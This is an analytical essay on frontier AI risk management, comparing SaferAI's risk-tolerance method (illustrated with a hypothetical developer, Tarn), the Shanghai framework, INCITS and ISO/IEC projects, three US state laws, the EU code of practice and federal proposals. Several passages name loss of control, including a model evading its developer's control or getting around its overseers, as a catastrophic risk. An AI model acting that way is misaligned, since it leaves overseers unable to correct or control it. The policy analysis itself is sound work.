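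Once a developer sets any two of the tolerance, the test score and the strength of the safeguards, the third is determined. The biology experiment at Tarn, the hypothetical developer, is an example. In the earlier invented estimates, a capable group attempts an attack in 1 year out of 25, and a workable plan leads to a successful attack 1 time in 11. Each percentage point the model adds to the success rate on the planning task therefore raises the yearly risk by 1/25 × 0.01 × 1/11, or 1 in 27,500.

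Suppose Tarn will tolerate an added risk of 1 in 5,500 a year. That allows a gain of 5 points after safeguards. If a group that the safeguards stop falls back on web search, Tarn needs the following:

| Gain over web search (risk indicator) | Share of attempts the safeguards must stop (control indicator) |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 0% |
| 10 points | 50% |
| 35 points | 86% |
| 50 points | 90% |

The calculation can also start from the safeguards. Campos and colleagues observe that few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so a developer often has to treat its safeguards as fixed and limit the model's capabilities instead. If Tarn's best filter stops 80% of attempts, the largest gain it can accept is 25 points. Its model's gain is 35, so Tarn would have to pause development until its safeguards improved. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor NIST's framework has a trigger this definite.

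The method also has experts build a risk model before they choose a test. They use the risk model to identify the tasks that would matter, and those tasks become the test. For example, a panel might decide which hacking task an AI model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's odds of planting malware in an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. Developers tend to work in the opposite order, choosing an existing test and then wondering what a high score means.

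Most of this work can take place before the final training run. The developer sets its risk tolerance and thresholds, predicts from the planned computing power which thresholds the model will cross, and prepares the safeguards. There is less commercial pressure to choose a generous limit at that stage because no finished product is waiting for release. During training the developer measures the indicators repeatedly, partly because a loss of control could happen before release. Red teams also look for dangers that the risk model missed.

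A developer divides its total tolerance among hazards. If it wants a better coding model, it can allot more of the total to cyber attacks, but then has less left for biology. Under a single total, Tarn could not give each new hazard the whole tolerance.

The weak point is linking a score to a probability, which Campos and colleagues acknowledge is hard with current methods. As in the earlier cyber example, the limit depends on guesses about attackers. If a capable group attempts an attack in 1 year out of 10 instead of 1 in 25, the permitted gain after safeguards falls from 5 points to 2.

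The proposal is also weaker on loss of control. For models that could cause harm without a malicious user, it calls for "assurance processes", meaning methods that give positive evidence that a model is safe. No such process gave strong guarantees for language models in early 2025, so a developer could offer only a credible plan to create one.

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process. Until then, the developer should set it openly, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. They would also separate the manager who owns a risk from the chief risk officer who challenges that manager's decisions. Tarn's head of product could still own the biological risk, but a senior colleague would be responsible for challenging decisions about it, and internal auditors would report to the board.

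### The Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework with almost the same title in July 2025. It covers misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks to society. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, named the same four risks at a panel discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *From principles to practice*, and gave labour market disruption as an example of systemic risk.

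The framework sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark outcomes the drafters consider unacceptable. Both cover cyber attacks, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control.

| | SaferAI | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Every known risk, unless scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply | Misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks |
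| Limits | A yearly probability of a stated harm, converted into paired indicators | Yellow and red lines, mostly in words |
| Who sets them | Ideally a regulator; for now the developer | The two organisations drafted them; developers choose whether to adopt them |
| Action at the limit | Hold development until safeguards are strong enough | Stronger safeguards past yellow; suspend development or deployment past red |

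Two developers that adopted ready-made red lines would at least be working to the same wording, whereas with SaferAI's method Tarn could choose a tolerance of 1 in 5,500 and a competitor 1 in 50. But the red lines have no probabilities, so they are as hard to compare across hazards as the American companies' levels. Shanghai AI Laboratory also trains its own models, so the limits it drafted are partly for itself.

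### The American frontier AI project

In June 2026 the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) began recruiting companies, officials, academics and civil society groups for project 594202x, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI", according to *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). ANSI coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, represents the country in ISO, and accredits INCITS and other organisations to write the standards.

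The project is for the most advanced general-purpose systems, whose capabilities "may introduce distinct risks to public safety and security". ANSI gives advanced cyber threats and biological threats as examples, and the framework is to cover every stage of risk management. A standard with that scope would almost certainly name severe misuse, but it is less certain to name loss of control. ANSI does not list loss of control, although Rohit Israni, who chairs the INCITS committee on AI, referred to "increasingly autonomous and capable systems" when he explained the need for the project.

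INCITS, an accredited standards body, has therefore concluded that frontier AI needs its own framework. Its AI committee is the American group that takes part in SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee behind ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, according to INCITS's *AI* page. INCITS had also adopted ISO/IEC 23894 word for word as an American national standard, which ANSI's web store sells. The committee would have had little reason to write a new framework if it had thought that guidance sufficient for frontier developers.

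Its members have been careful not to call the older standards inadequate. The programme for a July conference, ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), describes the framework as a complement to existing governance. ANSI (2026) reported in its Chinese-language newsletter that speakers at the conference agreed that frontier risk assessment builds on decades of practice. On this view, the project adds a layer for frontier models on top of ISO/IEC 42001.

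ANSI has announced no timetable, and no draft was public by early October 2026. The conference programme calls the framework "newly approved", which presumably refers to the project and not to a text, because the June notice describes the framework as something members will develop. The "202x" in the number looks like a placeholder for the year of publication.

The framework will draw on "the risk management processes published by leading developers", which is the best clue to its contents. Those companies are specific about hazards and actions but vague about how much risk they accept. A standard compiled from their documents would therefore probably pass the tests on naming the risk and tying a limit to an action, but let each company set the limit. Deepika Raman, lead author of Berkeley's proposed thresholds, spoke on the July panel about the project. If researchers like her join the drafting,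 the committee will at least have proposals for specific limits to consider.

### SC 42's newer projects

In October 2024, SC 42 circulated a proposal for a new document, ISO/IEC's *Information technology -- Artificial Intelligence -- Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), numbered TS 25568. According to the proposal, ISO/IEC 23894 has no objectives or risk sources specific to generative AI, and gives too little detail on the consequences of a risk or the factors that make it likely. The proposal also says that ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls for generative AI, and that the existing standards do not establish which organisation should deal with which risk, so a company may have to manage a risk it cannot control.

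These criticisms come from the people who wanted the new project, and SC 42 did not endorse them by circulating them. They still support the claim by Ziosi and colleagues that the drafters of both standards had other kinds of AI in mind.

The first risk on the proposers' list is that malicious users gain easy access to dangerous knowledge, for example about CBRN weapons and malware. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the public text of ISO/IEC 23894 mentions CBRN weapons or malware. But the same entry adds that this easy access makes researchers more productive, and the rest of the list covers matters such as copyright, leaks of sensitive information and convincing falsehoods. The list does not include loss of control, and the closest entry concerns people who rely on a system so much that it can manipulate them.

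National standards bodies had until 22 January 2025 to vote on the project. The last milestone on the form is 20 January 2027, evidently the target publication date. Even if the bodies approved the project and drafting is on schedule, developers cannot use the document yet. It would also be guidance, like ISO/IEC 23894.

A newer project, ISO/IEC 42119-8, is meant to set a common method for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI, so that results from different organisations are consistent and comparable. Singapore proposed it in time for SC 42's meeting there in April 2026. InDiplomacy (2026) reports that more than 250 experts from over 35 countries were due to attend.

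An agreed test method would make developers' results easier to compare. Tarn tested 20 graduates with an ordinary version of its model. If a competitor tested five, or fine-tuned its model first, the two results would not be comparable. The method could specify the size of the groups, how hard testers must try to bring out the model's abilities, and how much time a red team gets. But a standard for how to test would not require anyone to test for biological misuse or define what result is too high. It would help with catastrophic risk mainly if another document, such as the INCITS framework, required developers to use it.

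SC 42 also agreed in 2021 to vote on a project on the controllability of automated AI systems, according to its parent committee (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). ISO/IEC published the resulting specification, TS 8200, in 2024. It covers how an operator can observe an automated system, take control of it and hand control back. In 2023 SC 42 agreed to vote on guidance for human oversight. Both subjects are relevant to loss of control, though mainly for systems that accept the operator's intervention.

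The parent committee's account of SC 42's meetings from 2019 to April 2023 includes no project title that refers to frontier models or dangerous capabilities. Such a project could come from the United States. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the trade body of the leading developers, recommended that NIST send SC 42 guidance on testing advanced general-purpose AI, as an extension of the existing standards. The INCITS framework could also go to SC 42, since the INCITS committee already takes part in its work.

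### Speed

This path can take years, as it did for ISO/IEC 42001. SC 42 set up an advisory group on an AI management system in October 2019 and approved a project plan in October 2020. ISO and IEC published the standard 38 months later, in December 2023.

Revision is slow too. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), although they can start earlier. On the usual cycle, ISO/IEC 23894 would come up for revision in early 2028. If SC 42 then needed another 38 months, the new edition would appear in spring 2031, more than eight years after ChatGPT's release.

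Trade bodies publish much faster than standards committees. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026, roughly one every six weeks. They include papers on the security of AI agents and on thresholds for biological risk. But the Forum only has to satisfy a handful of companies and can label a paper "preliminary" and replace it later, while an ISO committee has to find wording that dozens of countries will vote for.

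NIST is trying to shorten the early stages of standards development with "zero drafts". It asks outsiders which topics matter most, publishes a concept paper, writes a full draft and revises it after comments. It then gives the draft to a private standards body with a proposal for a new project, hoping this will help members reach consensus more quickly. This seems likely to save months because members would start from a complete text, but it does not shorten the votes that follow. When the project began, ANSI (2025) described the need for standards to keep up with advances in AI without making the process less rigorous.

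The most relevant zero draft covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and one of the six task groups in NIST's renamed consortium is working on it. In September 2025, the Forum commented on the outline and asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI, because developers cannot specify in advance everything such a model can do.

Some parts of a frontier standard would go out of date much sooner than others. A threshold of 60% on Cybench might mean little within a year, but a duty to test for help with biological attacks, set a limit before training and stop at that limit could last for decades. A committee could put the lasting duties in the standard and keep the tests in a separate list that it updates every few months. SaferAI's method suits this arrangement because the tolerance stays the same when a developer replaces an outdated test with a harder one.

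### Who writes the standards

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the INCITS project in ANSI's notice and chaired the July panel about it. A Microsoft employee sat on the panel, and ANSI (2026) lists an Anthropic employee as another speaker that day. The vice chair of the INCITS committee on AI is from Google, and its international representative is from Microsoft.

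The wider membership is more varied. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed 42 participants in April 2024. Most were companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia and the tractor maker John Deere. Five were federal agencies, including NIST and the NSA, and two were universities. Only the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, focused mainly on catastrophic risk.

Developers should help write the standards. They have run more tests for dangerous capabilities than anyone else, and a committee without them might write requirements that no developer could follow. Some of the Frontier Model Forum's requests would also make testing stricter. In its comments to NIST, the Forum recommended that virologists and microbiologists with laboratory experience help assess biological risk, and noted the value of having outside assessors confirm a company's own results.

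The Forum's wording on marginal risk is more worrying. The Forum wants evaluators to consider, in many cases, the risk a system adds "relative to other available applications and resources, including non-AI tools". A competitor's model without safeguards is an available application, so if INCITS used that phrase in its framework without fixing a baseline, the baseline could rise with each release, as it did with Tarn's four successive models.

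Competing companies can usually agree on procedures. They will find it harder to agree on a numerical limit that could stop one of them from launching a product, and a consensus process lets them leave the limit out. Big companies can also pay staff to attend meetings for years, which a university group with a two-year grant usually cannot do.

American firms have less power in SC 42, where every national body has an equal vote. But developers from other countries also take part. The proposed leader of the project on generative AI risk, for example, had an email address at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models.

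Developers are best placed to write the testing methods, but their conflict of interest is greatest when setting the risk limit. It would be sensible for the committee to write most of the methods and a public body to set the limit. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set a risk tolerance. However, few public bodies have the technical staff to do this.

### What became of the safety institutes' role

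Government AI safety institutes looked like an answer to that problem in 2024. By August of that year, Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada had each set one up. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argued that they had technical expertise, the credibility of a government and the ability to bring people together. They also did not need to sell their documents, unlike ISO and IEC, which depend partly on income from selling standards.

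The paper compared three groups in which the institutes could work:

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
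| SC 42's worldwide membership | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

The paper assigned thresholds to the smallest group of like-minded countries, on the grounds that such standards reflect a group's values and appetite for risk. That is reasonable, and it implies that SC 42 is a poor place to look for a limit. But thresholds set by only the 11 signatories would have less legitimacy, because an engineered pathogen would spread beyond their borders.

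The signatories do not appear to have published any joint thresholds. The American institute, which would have been central to the plan, has changed its name twice and is now CAISSI. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025. In March 2026, NIST (2026) described CAISSI's work as leading evaluations of American and "adversary" AI systems and arranging voluntary agreements with frontier developers so that it can test models for national security risks before release. This work is useful, and CAISSI probably learns things from it that no standards committee knows.

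NIST's work on standards now supports industry. In February 2026 it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which prioritizes industry-led standards, American leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols and research on agent security, according to Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*. This should help companies that want their agents to log in securely to other firms' systems. The priorities do not include limiting catastrophic risk.

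Singapore has come closest to the 2024 idea. Its proposal on benchmarking and red teaming brings government testing experience to SC 42, though the work behind it came from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, rather than from Singapore's safety institute. The proposal covers testing methods and leaves others to set the limit.

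## What happens when laws rely on standards that set no limits?

When a law relies on standards that set no limits, the developer still chooses the limit, but exceeding it can become illegal. California, New York and Illinois have each passed such a law. The European Union goes further by expecting a developer to judge whether a model's risks are acceptable before proceeding, and a regulator can challenge that judgement.

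### Three state laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes as companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law firm interprets the act as its sponsor's attempt to move away from direct mandates and rely on transparency and reporting.

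The central section, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires such a company to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. The first is incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", and the second is the thresholds the company uses to assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

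New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same list, but it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. That gives New York better grounds to reject a one-line answer. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, repeats California's wording on standards and thresholds. In August 2026, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counted three states that had enacted laws of this kind, the third presumably being Illinois.

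| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Final version signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Passed by the legislature; framework duty begins 1 January 2028 |
| Standards | Developer describes how it approaches incorporating them | Developer describes in detail how it incorporates them | Same as California |
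| Thresholds | The developer's own | The developer's own | The developer's own |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

None of these provisions names a particular standard. A developer could cite ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework or perhaps the Frontier Model Forum's papers. If INCITS finishes its frontier AI framework, developers would have to consider that too. But the provisions require developers to describe an approach, so a company that adopted only a small part of a standard could probably comply by explaining which part.

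### How a lax limit stays legal

Suppose that Tarn, the hypothetical developer, is large enough for California's law to apply.

1. Tarn's framework states that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and uses NIST's framework. Both statements are true, but neither document gives Tarn a limit to copy.
2. Tarn therefore writes its own threshold. It will not release a model that raises the success rate on its biology test by more than 40 percentage points.
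3. Tarn tests its new model and finds a gain of 35 points.
4. The framework calls for a review of the safeguards before release. The head of product reviews the filter and finds it adequate.
5. Tarn publishes a summary of the assessment and releases the model.

Tarn has done what it promised, so the state attorney general has no obvious case against it. Yet Tarn's experts put the chance of an attack that kills 50,000 people at 1 in 500 a year. If Tarn had promised a 10-point limit, the same release would have been a violation. This gives Tarn's lawyers a reason to recommend the looser promise, although the risk of bad publicity may be a reason to make a stricter one.

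As under ISO/IEC 42001, Tarn could start with a 10-point limit and raise it later. It must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but the section does not require it to wait before acting. Read literally, this would let Tarn raise the limit on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish its reasons a month later. A cautious lawyer would advise against this, because Tarn's website would still show the old limit and the law prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

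### What the laws add to the standards

The law's largest addition to the standards is legal force. If Tarn breaks its own release rule under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor can record a nonconformity. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the attorney general can also seek a civil penalty. The $1 million penalty is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. A court finding that a developer had ignored its own safety limit would probably hurt the developer more.

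The laws are also more specific about the danger. All three define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyber attack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
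- evading the control of its developer or user

The last item covers loss of control. The frameworks must also cover models that only the developer's staff use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

The definition has two weaknesses. It doesn't say how probable a "material" risk must be, so Tarn could argue that 1 in 500 a year is too low. The cyber wording also seems to exclude attacks directed by people. If a criminal gang used Tarn's model as an adviser while breaking into a hospital network, that would be severe misuse, but perhaps not a catastrophic risk under these statutes.

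It also helps that a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators were involved, by the time it releases a new model. Journalists and rival researchers could then see that Tarn's model gained 35 points against a limit of 40, and ask why the limit was 40. But developers can redact the summaries to protect trade secrets or security, so the most useful numbers may not appear.

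Only Illinois adds an audit. An earlier version of California's bill would have required one every year from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators removed that requirement. In Illinois the auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, may have no financial interest in the developer, and sees the unredacted documents. The developer cannot make payment depend on the result and must publish a redacted copy of the report.

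The Illinois auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks, and that section lets the developer set its own thresholds. At Tarn, the auditor could object if staff skipped the biology test, but could not cite any clause against a 40-point limit. The Illinois audit is still a stronger check than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit in most respects, because the client cannot narrow its scope.

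New York and Illinois also have provisions that could make federal guidance binding. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services may designate a federal guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead, and would violate state law by failing to meet it. Illinois's broader version requires the federal document to include independent audits, so NIST's voluntary documents would not qualify. New York could perhaps designate a future version of the October 2026 practices, but those also let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

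New York's office can also write rules, which the alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats as one of the act's distinctive features. If the office tried to use this power to impose a capability threshold, it would probably be challenged in court, because the legislature's stated intent was to increase transparency.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that developers can sign to help show that they comply. A developer that does not sign has to show compliance in another way. Meta declined to sign that summer, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

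That chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others. For each risk, they test the model, work out how its abilities could lead to harm, and estimate the probability and severity of that harm. Ziosi and colleagues found this step missing from most companies' frameworks. The estimate can be in words or on a grid, so Tarn could still use its scoring grid, though it would have to defend that choice.

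The signatory then defines risk tiers for each of the four risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The signatory explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, justifies that method and leaves a safety margin. It may proceed with development, release or use only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first act to make them acceptable, for example by withholding the model, restricting access or strengthening the safeguards and assessing the risks again.

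Suppose Tarn sets tiers at gains of 10, 30 and 60 points, and its rule is to accept a model in the second tier only if a red team fails to break the safeguards within a month. After fine-tuning, the model's gain is 50 points, which puts it in the second tier. The red team breaks the filter in an afternoon, so Tarn cannot release the model. But Tarn wrote the rule, and if it had instead required the filter to block 90% of a set of test questions, the model would have passed.

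Under the code, Tarn would have to justify the weaker rule to the Commission's AI Office, which receives the developer's framework and a report on each model. The AI Act lets the Commission demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. Under the Act's original timetable, these enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how strictly the Commission will treat a developer whose tiers look lax.

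| Test | The three state laws | EU code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Names the catastrophic risk? | Yes, including loss of control | Yes, including loss of control |
| Requires an assessment of it? | Requires the developer to describe its assessments and carry them out | Yes, including probability and severity |
| Sets a limit, or requires the developer to set one? | Requires the developer to describe its own thresholds | Requires the developer to set measurable tiers and justify them |
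| Ties crossing the limit to an action? | Only to the action in the developer's own framework | Yes; the developer may not proceed while the risk is unacceptable |

The right-hand column applies to companies that sign. They still propose the limit, but the regulator can reject it.

Standards could still weaken this arrangement. Under the AI Act, developers can use the code to show compliance until the European standards bodies produce a harmonised standard, which the EU would recognise as evidence of compliance. If that standard let each organisation set its own risk criteria, as ISO/IEC 23894 does, developers might find it easier to meet than the code.

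### A federal minimum

Because the state laws "do not guarantee that frameworks meet a standard of adequacy", ARI's blueprint proposes that a federal regulator write minimum standards for developers' frameworks. The proposal covers companies that have used at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

Each framework would address five areas: CBRN and explosive threats, offensive cyber capability, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, including loss of control. For each area, the developer would state how it tests, why those tests are sufficient, which results trigger a response, and when it will notify the government. It would also state the conditions for stopping development or deployment. If a safeguard's adequacy is disputed, work should halt until the dispute is resolved.

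Government examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and, separately, whether the framework meets the federal minimum. At Tarn, they would check whether the gain stayed under 40 points and whether that limit is too high. ARI would eventually let accredited private firms help with the first check but would never delegate the second. It also notes that no healthy market of such firms exists, which is a practical problem for Illinois, where audits begin in 2028.

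The blueprint leaves the choice of a limit to a regulator, who would draw on industry practice, technical analysis from CAISI and independent research. ARI argues that developers should contribute to the standards but not write them. ARI also asserts that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier model releases "based on unspecified criteria". If so, an undisclosed limit is already in use, and publishing one would at least let developers plan for it.

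### Would fixed minimums go out of date?

One objection to a regulator's minimum is that it would soon be obsolete. ARI concedes this about its own measure of who is covered, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If the computing power needed fell to a third every year, a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 10²⁶ in 2027, which is no longer above the state laws' threshold. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* offers a partial remedy. It requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model" in line with the technology and widely accepted standards, but the recommendations are not binding.

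ARI answers the objection with regular reviews and a rule that safety margins can never fall below those of the previous cycle. Technical requirements could loosen if the science improved, as long as the public was no less safe. This is sensible, but the regulator could enforce it only if it could measure the margin. If Tarn replaced its biology test with a harder one, someone would have to work out which score on the new test carried the same risk as 40 points on the old one. Researchers cannot yet make that kind of risk estimate with confidence.

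For dangers that arise between reviews, ARI proposes emergency orders to halt development or recall a model. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of "present or imminent severe harm". Such orders would suit a case where an agent was attacking hospitals, but they probably would not cover Tarn's model, because an attack with a 1 in 500 chance of happening in a given year is hard to call imminent.

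The objection has more force against particular test scores than against the duty to have an adequate limit. Laws that freeze the rules can also become outdated. At a December 2026 panel on whether federal law should override state laws, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised a three-year override in a proposed federal act, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He was defending the states' freedom to respond to new risks, but his reasoning also supports letting a regulator update a minimum without waiting for a new statute.

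### What Congress might do

Congress has not passed any of these ideas. A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A power to block models implies a limit, but its effect would depend largely on who defined "unsafe" and whether they published the definition.

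In the House, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act originally barred states from imposing new substantive duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which could have threatened Illinois's audit requirement. On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

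Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for mandatory risk frameworks, but expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) notes that states may move faster. If new state laws copy California's wording, more developers will have to publish their limits, but they will still set those limits themselves.
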